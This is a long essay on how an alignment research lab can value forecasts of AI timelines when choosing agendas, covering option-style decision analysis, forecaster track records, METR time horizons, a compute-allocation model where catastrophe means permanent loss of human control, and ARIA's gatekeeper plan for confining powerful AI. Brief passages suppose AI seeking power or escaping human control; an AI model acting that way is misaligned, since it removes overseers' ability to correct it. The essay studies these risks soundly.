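Suppose a piece of research is worth 20 researcher-years and would take people 10 to do now. If the lab defers it and capable AI researchers become available in time, people would need only 2 researcher-years to supervise them. If the AI researchers don't arrive in time, the research never gets done. Doing the research now yields a net 10 researcher-years, while deferring it yields an expected 18 multiplied by the chance that the plan works, so deferral is better only if that chance is above about 56 percent. For the plan to work, the AI systems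 have to be good enough at this kind of work, the lab has to have access to them, and enough time has to remain for people to use the results.

These conditions depend more on how long AI systems will be useful for alignment research before they become dangerous than on the date of either change. That period could be short. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a forecasting model with parameters chosen by Kokotajlo, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of its arrival before 2030 rose from 46 to 69 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend lasts and that frontier research behaves like their small tasks. But if the extrapolation is roughly right, the progress that makes AI systems more useful as researchers also leaves less time to use them.

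A lab may also have trouble telling when the handover is possible. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. A lab can run the same kind of trial by giving each new model a piece of the lab's finished research to redo. This would cost little, and the result would bear directly on whether to defer.

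### Where financial options are a poor guide

Real-options theory adapts methods for pricing share options. A trader can reproduce the payoff of a share option by holding the right mixture of shares and debt, so the option's price doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about where the shares are heading. No traded asset tracks the success of agent foundations, so a lab has to supply its own probabilities and payoffs. The calculations for S and L are ordinary decision analysis with a second decision added, and a formula for pricing share options wouldn't improve them. Great precision isn't needed anyway, because even for business investments, simple rules about how far the benefits must exceed the costs often do nearly as well as the theoretically best timing.

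A share option also has a known expiry date, whereas a lab's option to start L expires when too little time remains to finish it, and the lab may find out only afterwards. In the factory example, waiting a year stops being worthwhile when the chance of losing the opportunity during that year exceeds 22 percent. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a median arrival time of five years implies a 13 percent chance of arrival within a year, and a median of three years implies 21 percent. The factory and AGI cases aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that shorter timelines can remove most of the benefit of waiting, even for someone who expects to learn a lot.

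When a firm loses an opportunity, it is usually because a competitor has taken the market. Other alignment labs are less of a threat to an alignment lab, since it can normally use what they publish, which can even be a reason to wait. Competition between AI companies matters more, because a company that has settled on a design and is racing to release it may refuse a safety method it would have accepted a year earlier.

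Research teams also deteriorate in a way that shares don't. If a lab pauses L for two years, the theorists will find other jobs, and the lab may be left with only their notes and the option to recruit again. In the example, this could easily push L below the 74 percent it has to retain. Staging can cause some of the damage. A researcher whose funding is reviewed every year has reason to start looking elsewhere well before the review, and people with families or visas to consider may not take the job at all. Longer stages, or a promise of several months' pay if a project stops, would reduce the problem but leave the lab less flexible.

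Huchzermeier and Loch (2001), in *Project Management Under Risk*, found that in research and development, more variability can make flexibility less valuable, and less likely to be worth using, if the uncertainty clears up only after the last decision. This is an exception to option theory's best-known lesson, that uncertainty makes an option more valuable because the holder can take the good outcomes and decline the bad ones. Research managers face uncertainty about budgets, schedules, performance and requirements as well as about the final payoff. *On the Value of Flexibility in R&D Projects* revisits the question with the same set-up, and measures the value of flexibility as the difference between a project's value under active and passive management. By that measure, the two-agenda lab's flexibility is worth 0.61.

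Suppose L's payoff after a switch, if arrival is late, could be anywhere from 0 to 16.2, with an average of 8.1, instead of exactly 8.1. The lab now faces far more uncertainty, but if it learns the payoff only when L is finished, the right to switch is still worth 0.61. A pilot that revealed the payoff before the switch would make that right more valuable, because the lab could stay with S whenever L looked poor. If AI progress became so erratic that the panel's accuracy fell from 70 to 60 percent, the right to switch would be worth nothing.

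## How accurate capability forecasts have been

The panel's 70 percent accuracy in the two-agenda example was an assumption. Each percentage point of accuracy above 54.5 percent adds 0.066 units to the panel's value, so a lab considering paying for a real panel needs evidence of how accurate forecasters have been. Forecasters now have a substantial record on questions a few months to three years ahead, such as the best score on a named test by the end of the year, but none on when transformative AI will arrive, because nobody can properly score those forecasts until it does.

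### Forecasts that have come due

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity, along with nearer events that could be used to check their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Four of these questions concerned AI systems' results on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each question, the table shows the probability the two groups gave to the result AI systems achieved.

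| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the experts' probabilities had been right and the four results independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500, or 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities. But the same advances in language models led to all four results, so they weren't independent, and the tournament's record on AI is closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

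The forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters still failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that didn't beat the trend rule either. (The rule had an easy time, since many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.)

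The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its forecasts of benchmark progress have also been too low. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The institute acknowledges that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress and that the 2022 tournament showed the same pattern.

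In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compared many forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies reached $100 billion in July.

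The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

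Another group's forecasts were much more accurate. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress over the coming year. Many were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

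| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some weeks after the survey opened, the organisers helped the forecasters by adding the higher starting scores set by OpenAI's o3 model, about 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath. The forecasters' record on the benchmarks is still good, but they did worse on revenue, as AI companies earned about twice what they expected.

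The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were, which is close to what an alignment lab wants to know. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. The median forecast was only 30 percent for a rise from medium to high in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that rating rose too. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help someone with little training.

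A panel that is right 70 percent of the time would be on the right side of even odds in about two cases out of three, but a coin would do at least that well half the time. To distinguish such a panel from one at the 54.5 percent threshold, a lab would need results from about 35 independent yes-or-no questions similar to the one it cares about (allowing two standard errors). No group of forecasters has published nearly that many results on when AI systems cross danger thresholds.

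### METR's time horizon and the faster trends of 2026

METR measures how long human experts take to complete various software tasks, then gives the tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length that it completes 80 percent of the time. Forecasters can track time horizons from model to model, and unlike benchmark scores, they have no maximum of 100 percent. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and by December 2025 the 50 percent horizon was nearly five hours, ahead of the trend. The research funder ARIA has used the trend in its planning.

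LEAP's year-end forecasts of the 80 percent horizon were nearly reached before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but three days before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

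The median expert also expected the 80 percent horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. The Mythos figure is less than one and a half doublings short of that. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027, or in late 2026 at a faster rate. Superforecasters gave a median of 2028. They had predicted slower progress than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but on this question they predicted an earlier date.

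Turning a time horizon into the date of a dangerous capability is much harder. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has used METR's measure to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say the method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend in time horizons will speed up.

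Forecasters who agree on every measurement so far and assume steady exponential growth could still differ by more than three years, depending on the doubling time and the horizon they think is required. If the 80 percent horizon needs to reach one working year, or about 2,000 hours, it has to double a little over nine times from the Mythos result. That would happen in roughly mid-2029 if each doubling takes four months, and late 2031 if each takes seven. If the horizon needs to reach three working years instead, the dates are around the end of 2029 and late 2032.

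Both inputs can change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model impressed him.

Several other trends also sped up later in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI reported in its November 11 brief that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. METR calculated from OpenAI's records that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

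ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, shows how little a forecaster can learn from a very low score. Frontier models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. Todd attributes some of his own errors to assuming that scores rise in a straight line. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

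These results support extending trends less clearly than the 2022 tournament did, where it was as accurate as anything the forecasters did. A lab that extended the 2022–2025 trends would have predicted slower progress than occurred in 2026, but it would still have been more accurate than the median expert on most of these measures.

### Dates that nobody can score yet

Forecasts in the best-known survey of AI researchers became much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, although the questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 round received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

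The researchers may have been right to change their minds, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. But anyone who had based a ten-year plan on the 2022 median would soon have seen that median shift by 13 years. The median also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning these into one curve takes several judgement calls.

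LEAP's median expert puts AGI in 2050, given that it arrives before 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The question is when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so panellists are partly predicting one another's opinions. The institute revised its first LEAP report after readers pointed out an error involving another question of this kind.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is at the other end of the range. It described month by month how AI might automate its own development by 2027, which was their most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. The scenario's detail makes its early parts unusually easy to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised that figure to about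 75 percent. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, compared with a prediction of 85 percent, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. METR's time horizons grew at 66 percent of the pace on the graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, though, and the 80 percent time horizon slightly outpaced a central run of the model used to make the graph.

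A scenario that runs at two-thirds to three-quarters of its predicted speed has done well compared with the 2022 tournament. But the grades cover only its opening, and its most important prediction, a takeoff to superintelligence over the course of 2027, isn't due yet. In the meantime, the forecasts have moved in both directions:

- In late 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI went from about 2027 to about 2030.
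- In April 2026, his median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, he gave a 50 percent chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

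They made the November change after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates as highly robust signals about timelines. They rate the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they have predicted AI capabilities. Computing power, for example, is necessary for progress but doesn't guarantee it. The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous, because Sarma and colleagues warn elsewhere that forecasters share social networks and incentives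 that can lead them to make the same mistakes.

So far, forecasters' short-range records haven't helped show whose long-range forecasts a lab should trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. This makes sense, because two people can expect the same test scores and disagree about how much the scores mean. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

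Politics may make it harder to forecast when AI capabilities will arrive. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people with good records of forecasting AI earned them mostly on technical questions. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, the technical predictions largely held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Governments and companies can now delay new capabilities by slowing development. Lifland and colleagues explicitly left such slowdowns out of their November forecast.

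A panel is worth less to a lab that doesn't know how accurate it is. Suppose the two-agenda lab thinks a panel on transformative AI is equally likely to be right 70 percent of the time or to be no better than a coin flip. The lab then has to treat the panel as right 60 percent of the time, which makes the panel worth 0.36. If the lab could first learn which kind of panel it had, it would listen only to a good one, and its expected gain would be 0.51. A published track record would therefore be worth up to the difference, 0.15, to this lab before it heard any forecasts about transformative AI.

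### How errors change the value of a forecast

A consistent bias does no damage if the lab knows about it. Suppose a panel's probabilities for early arrival are far too low. It gives 15 percent when its evidence favours early arrival and 5 percent when its evidence favours late arrival, and the evidence points the right way 70 percent of the time. Both numbers are below the lab's 36 percent threshold, so a lab that takes them literally always picks L and gets 5.8, less than the 6.4 it would have got from S without the panel. A lab that knows about the bias can treat 15 percent as "early" and 5 percent as "late", and gains the full 1.02.

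The correction has to fit the particular group and quantity. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier competition underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. The LEAP panel underestimated progress on programming problems, while *AI 2027* overestimated progress on several measures. Forecasters also correct their own mistakes. Todd had corrected his two main ones by the end of 2025, so a lab that kept adjusting his forecasts upwards would have corrected for them twice.

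Shared errors are harder to fix. The table shows what the two-agenda lab gains from consulting more than one panel when each is right 70 percent of the time. In the middle column, there is a 50 percent chance that all the panels rely on the same evidence and give the same answer. Otherwise, their errors are independent.

| Panels consulted | Independent errors | Errors shared half the time | Errors always shared |
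|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.30 | 1.02 |

A second panel adds little even when its errors are independent of the first's, because if the two disagree, the lab knows no more than it did before consulting either. A third panel can break the tie. If the first two share half their errors, the second adds only 0.06 units, far less than the 0.4 units that a panel cost in the earlier example, and if they share all their errors, it adds nothing.

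Much of the recent agreement about timelines probably comes from people relying on the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people reconsidered their timelines in November 2026 in response to the same METR report. They included the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. A lab that consulted several of them that month would have heard METR's estimate several times. To get a useful second opinion, it would need someone working from different evidence, such as the lab's own trial of whether new models can redo its past research.

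A forecast also loses value over time. Suppose new public evidence halves a panel's advantage over a coin-flip every six months. A panel that is right 70 percent of the time when it reports is effectively right 60 percent of the time after six months and 55 percent after a year. Its value to the two-agenda lab falls from 1.02 to 0.36 and then to 0.03, and reaches zero about a month later. A lab that can move staff in a few weeks would get most of the value, but one that has to wait for next year's hiring round would get almost none and should instead use whatever forecasts are available then.

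How long a forecast stays useful depends on the lab's cut-off between "early" and "late". If "early" means before 2033, the AI Futures Project's central forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are all early, despite the revisions, while the medians from LEAP and the 2023 researcher survey are late. For a lab with that cut-off, the latest revision matters much less than which group it believes, and neither group's record on one-year questions is enough to decide that.

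## Which uncertainty is worth paying to reduce

A lab that can't tell whose dates to believe could pay for a forecast of something else. In the discussion under his 2022 post, Wentworth suggested a different target. He thought most people who estimate timelines would do more useful work if they asked which AI architecture will become dangerous first. (An architecture is the basic design of a system, such as the transformer behind today's language models.)

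### Architecture or date

Daniel Paleka, who started the exchange, thought researchers choosing a direction should care most about whether the first dangerous models will resemble current ones. Tools for looking inside transformers might fail completely on another architecture. Of Anthropic's 2022 interpretability results, he thought the only ones with a chance of carrying over were those on superposition, the idea that a network packs many concepts into overlapping sets of neurons.

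Paleka also thought the date was strongly correlated with the architecture. Adam Jermyn explained that if AGI comes soon, developers will probably build it with something like today's deep learning, while a longer wait gives them time to invent something else. Wentworth accepted the correlation but said the causation runs from architecture to date. Jermyn replied that some information about dates has nothing to do with architecture. For example, if humanity lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, AGI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to develop designs that are more efficient in theory but far from usable today.

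People's views on the current architecture correlate with when they expect AGI. For a lab buying a forecast, the strength of that correlation matters more than which one causes the other. The correlation is fairly strong in the positions Sarma and colleagues describe. People who think the current architecture needs only incremental improvements tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it needs a few targeted innovations expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

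In *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research*, Helm-Burger's main worry about AI arriving very early was that it would have an unfamiliar design. It might come from a group that copied the human brain's capabilities without its compassion, or from a small team that stumbled on a much better algorithm. His proposed testing facility would still be useful, because many of its methods, such as running a model very slowly or wiping its memory and repeating a test, would work on almost any architecture.

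The table uses invented payoffs and probabilities to show how both facts could affect a lab's choice among three agendas. Early arrival has a 40 percent chance, as before. The current architecture has a 90 percent chance of being the dangerous one if arrival is early, and a 50 percent chance if it is late.

| | Early, current architecture (0.36) | Early, new architecture (0.04) | Late, current architecture (0.30) | Late, new architecture (0.30) | Expected payoff |
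|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on current models | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 6.34 |
| Foundational theory | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4.70 |
| Evaluation work | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |

With no forecast, the lab picks interpretability. It would switch to theory if it learned that the date was late or that the architecture was new. Knowing the date for certain is worth 1.20, knowing the architecture is worth 2.14, and knowing both is worth 2.30, so a lab that already knew the architecture would gain only 0.16 from learning the date.

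Knowing the date is valuable here mostly because it is evidence about the architecture. If the date and architecture were independent, with the same overall probabilities for each, knowing the date would be worth only 0.24. Wentworth is therefore right about the best uncertainty for this lab to reduce, though knowing the date would still help the lab, as his critics say.

An imperfect forecast can call for a switch to different work than a perfect one would. If a panel that is right 70 percent of the time predicts a new architecture, the lab should move to evaluation work, because theory would do badly if the panel were wrong. Theory becomes the better choice only if the panel is right at least about 80 percent of the time. The 70 percent panel on architecture is worth 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an equally accurate panel on dates. A panel on architecture would need to be right only 61 percent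 of the time to be worth as much as the panel on dates.

Nobody has shown that forecasters can reach even 61 percent on this question. Sarma and colleagues suggest using models' scores on reasoning tests built to resist memorisation as evidence of whether current approaches are sufficient. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 favours the current architecture by that indicator, although Sarma and colleagues caution that high scores on such tests may partly reflect adaptation to the format. If a lab halved its probability of a new architecture in response, the value of knowing the answer would also halve, to 1.07.

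Forecasting which AI architecture will take off first can also be dangerous. Thane Ruthenis pointed out that evidence for such a forecast amounts to easily checked advice to AI companies on how to build it. A lab would have to keep such research private or count the possible acceleration of AI development as a harm when deciding whether to fund it.

Ivan Vendrov suggested that dates have received so much attention anyway because many people use them to decide whether to work on AI safety at all, and these people far outnumber the researchers choosing between approaches. A forecast that draws people into the field can be worth paying for even if it is of little use to a lab that has already hired its researchers.

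### Uncertainty that changes the danger but not the choice

A fact can greatly affect the outcome and still be worth nothing to the person deciding. Economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives an example from a model of how a frontier AI lab should divide its computing power.

In the model, a regulator decides how much of the lab's compute goes to capability research, safety research and customers. At "full speed", the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The takeoff then lasts 18 months, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator tries to reduce that chance within two limits. In the main case, customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

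Gan then supposes that the regulator has to commit to fixed shares before learning which of 13 "safety technologies" is the true one. Each is a set of assumptions about how productive safety research is, how well its results transfer to stronger models, whether it benefits from a growing stock of compute, and whether the danger continues after the takeoff. In three of the 13, safety work also advances capability, which Gan calls spillover. A unit of safety compute in these cases speeds up capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would.

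Regret here is the extra chance of catastrophe that results from not knowing the technology. Gan calculates it as the chance of catastrophe under the committed shares minus the lowest chance that a regulator who knew the technology could have achieved within the same limits. The regulator chooses the shares that make the largest regret across the 13 technologies as small as possible. Unlike EVPI, which is a probability-weighted average of regrets, this rule doesn't require a probability for each technology. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the largest regret is a ceiling on EVPI whatever the probabilities are.

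One version of the model, "full redeployment", assumes that customers can immediately use the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff. Under this assumption, the regulator commits to 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety research and 35.5 percent for customers. The table gives the results for six of the 13 technologies.

| Safety technology | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With the committed shares | Regret (percentage points) |
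|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.00 |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.00 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.00 |
| Spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.44 |
| Spillover, and safety work scales with compute | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.90 |
| Spillover, weak productivity and poor transfer | 98.6% | 98.1% | 0.24 |

With the same shares, the chance of catastrophe is about 31 percent if safety research is highly productive and 97 percent if it is weak. Knowing which is true would not help the regulator choose, because the best shares it can afford are the same either way. For the ten technologies without spillover, committing to shares without knowing raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points across every budget and version of redeployment that Gan tried.

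Spillover matters because when safety work also speeds up capability, customers lose less from devoting more compute to it. A regulator who knew about the spillover would therefore devote still more compute to safety, which in the fourth row would lower the chance of catastrophe from 58.7 to about 53.2 percent. A regulator who doesn't know about it has to choose shares that would keep customers' losses acceptable without it.

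Learning whether spillover is present would therefore cut the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it, because the regulator still wouldn't know about the spillover. When Gan changed other assumptions in 12 variants of the model, the worst regret without spillover was at most 1.13 points, while the regret from spillover was between 7.2 and 10.7.

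Gan cautions that the information in this exercise is free and perfect, and that the regulator can't revise the shares later. The result therefore doesn't give the value of measuring safety productivity in general. Allowing revision would probably reduce the value of learning about spillover in advance, because the regulator would see capability milestones arriving ahead of schedule and could adjust the shares. Safety productivity below about 14 percent of the baseline can reverse the decision about whether to take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research, but all 13 technologies stay above that level.

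Timing has little effect on that decision. Gan gets the same answer for takeoffs of 9, 18 and 36 months. With full redeployment and the 11.5 percent budget, the compute should come from customers in the baseline, but from capability research if that research already uses more than 64 percent of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent. A company could check its research share in its own records, without a forecast.

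An alignment lab can check its own uncertainties in the same way, though it can't use Gan's percentages to choose an agenda because the model treats all safety research as one activity. If faster AI progress would halve the payoff of every agenda the lab is considering, a forecast of that progress wouldn't change their ranking. Evidence that one agenda also makes models more capable could change the ranking, because the harm would count against only that agenda.

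### Forecasts of what an action would change

A date forecast helps a lab assign probabilities to the columns of its payoff table, but the lab still has to guess the payoffs. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if someone takes a particular action, so it can help the lab estimate the payoffs.

In the original two-agenda example, L yields 9 if arrival is late. Suppose the lab instead thinks that figure is equally likely to be 4 or 14. It still picks S, with an expected payoff of 6.4. If it could learn the true figure first, it would pick L whenever the figure was 14, raising its expected payoff to 7.6. That information is worth 1.2, a little more than the 1.02 the lab would gain from a 70 percent panel on dates. It may be hard to get, though, and a pilot study might reveal more than a forecaster could.

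In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a panel of 15 experts placed making forecasts that can guide action among the field's highest priorities. A probability alone doesn't show what an action would change, so Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how timelines and capabilities would differ under different investment, strategic and diplomatic choices.

Those questions suit a government, which might be able to change the date. A single alignment lab usually can't, so it should ask about the results of its own work. For example, if it assigns ten people to monitoring tools, how likely is a major AI company to adopt the tools within two years? How would the answer change with five people?

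The Forecasting Research Institute also offers conditional policy forecasts to identify the most promising responses to global problems. Its researchers argue that their field has focused mostly on accuracy and too little on choosing questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of choosing them. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events before 2100 would most change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own view of the risk.

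McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction its answer would be expected to remove. They compared a selection of questions drawn from interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
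|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems disempower many people through administrative decisions? | 3.55% |
| Do developers have to shut down an AI that seeks power? | 1.59% |
| Do machines reach parity with human intelligence? | 0.14% |

The question about parity, the closest to an ordinary timelines question, scored about one forty-fifth as much as the question about deaths. But the eight forecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk and gave some of their answers in under a minute. The experts, who were more worried, tended to value questions about advanced capabilities and alignment more highly. The score measures changes in belief about extinction, so a lab could learn a great deal from a high-scoring question and still keep the same agenda. McCaslin and colleagues see such questions as an early step, and would next ask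 forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and what those policies would cost.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because they may reflect correlation instead of cause. Suppose AI companies' models look dangerous half the time, and companies expand testing in 80 percent of dangerous-looking periods and 20 percent of calm ones. Expansion cuts the chance of a serious incident by a third, from 36 to 24 percent in dangerous-looking periods and from 6 to 4 percent in calm ones. A forecaster who knows only whether a company has expanded testing should correctly predict a 20 percent chance of an incident if it has and 12 percent if it hasn't. A company that mistook this difference for the effect of expanded testing would cut back on testing, even though expansion reduces incidents.

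FutureSearch sells AI-generated forecasts that it says avoid this problem. Its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* limits them to cases where one person or organisation makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision will happen soon, and reversing it would be hard. In the testing example, the full context matters most. A forecaster who already knew how dangerous the models looked would learn nothing more about the danger from the company's decision to expand testing, and would correctly predict that expansion reduces the risk. An alignment lab choosing its next agenda could meet all four conditions if it were willing to show the forecaster its unpublished results and its doubts about its staff.

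## Organisations that changed plans because of forecasts or trends

Miles Brundage said in 2022 that he would think better of timelines research if he saw several cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of it, where the evidence they already had wouldn't have justified the change. Outsiders can rarely apply this test, because organisations seldom publish their reasons in enough detail. The British research agency ARIA did publish its reasons in enough detail in 2025, after cancelling an £18 million grant for AI safety research shortly before choosing who would get it.

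### ARIA's £18 million grant

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, spends public money on high-risk research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who wanted to put a "gatekeeper" between powerful AI systems and the places where people would use them. For an electricity grid, for example, experts would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. A powerful AI confined to a secure facility would then design a controller and prove that it met the specification. Only the controller would leave the facility, after its proof had been checked.

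One strand of the programme would build software for writing the models and checking the proofs. Another would adapt frontier AI models to do the modelling and proving, and a third would try out the results in industry.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published in April, set out two phases for the machine-learning strand. In Phase 1, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In Phase 2, one non-profit would get £18 million to do the research. ARIA's second *Safeguarded AI* call (2025) opened in June with a deadline of 1 October, and offered a grant running from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

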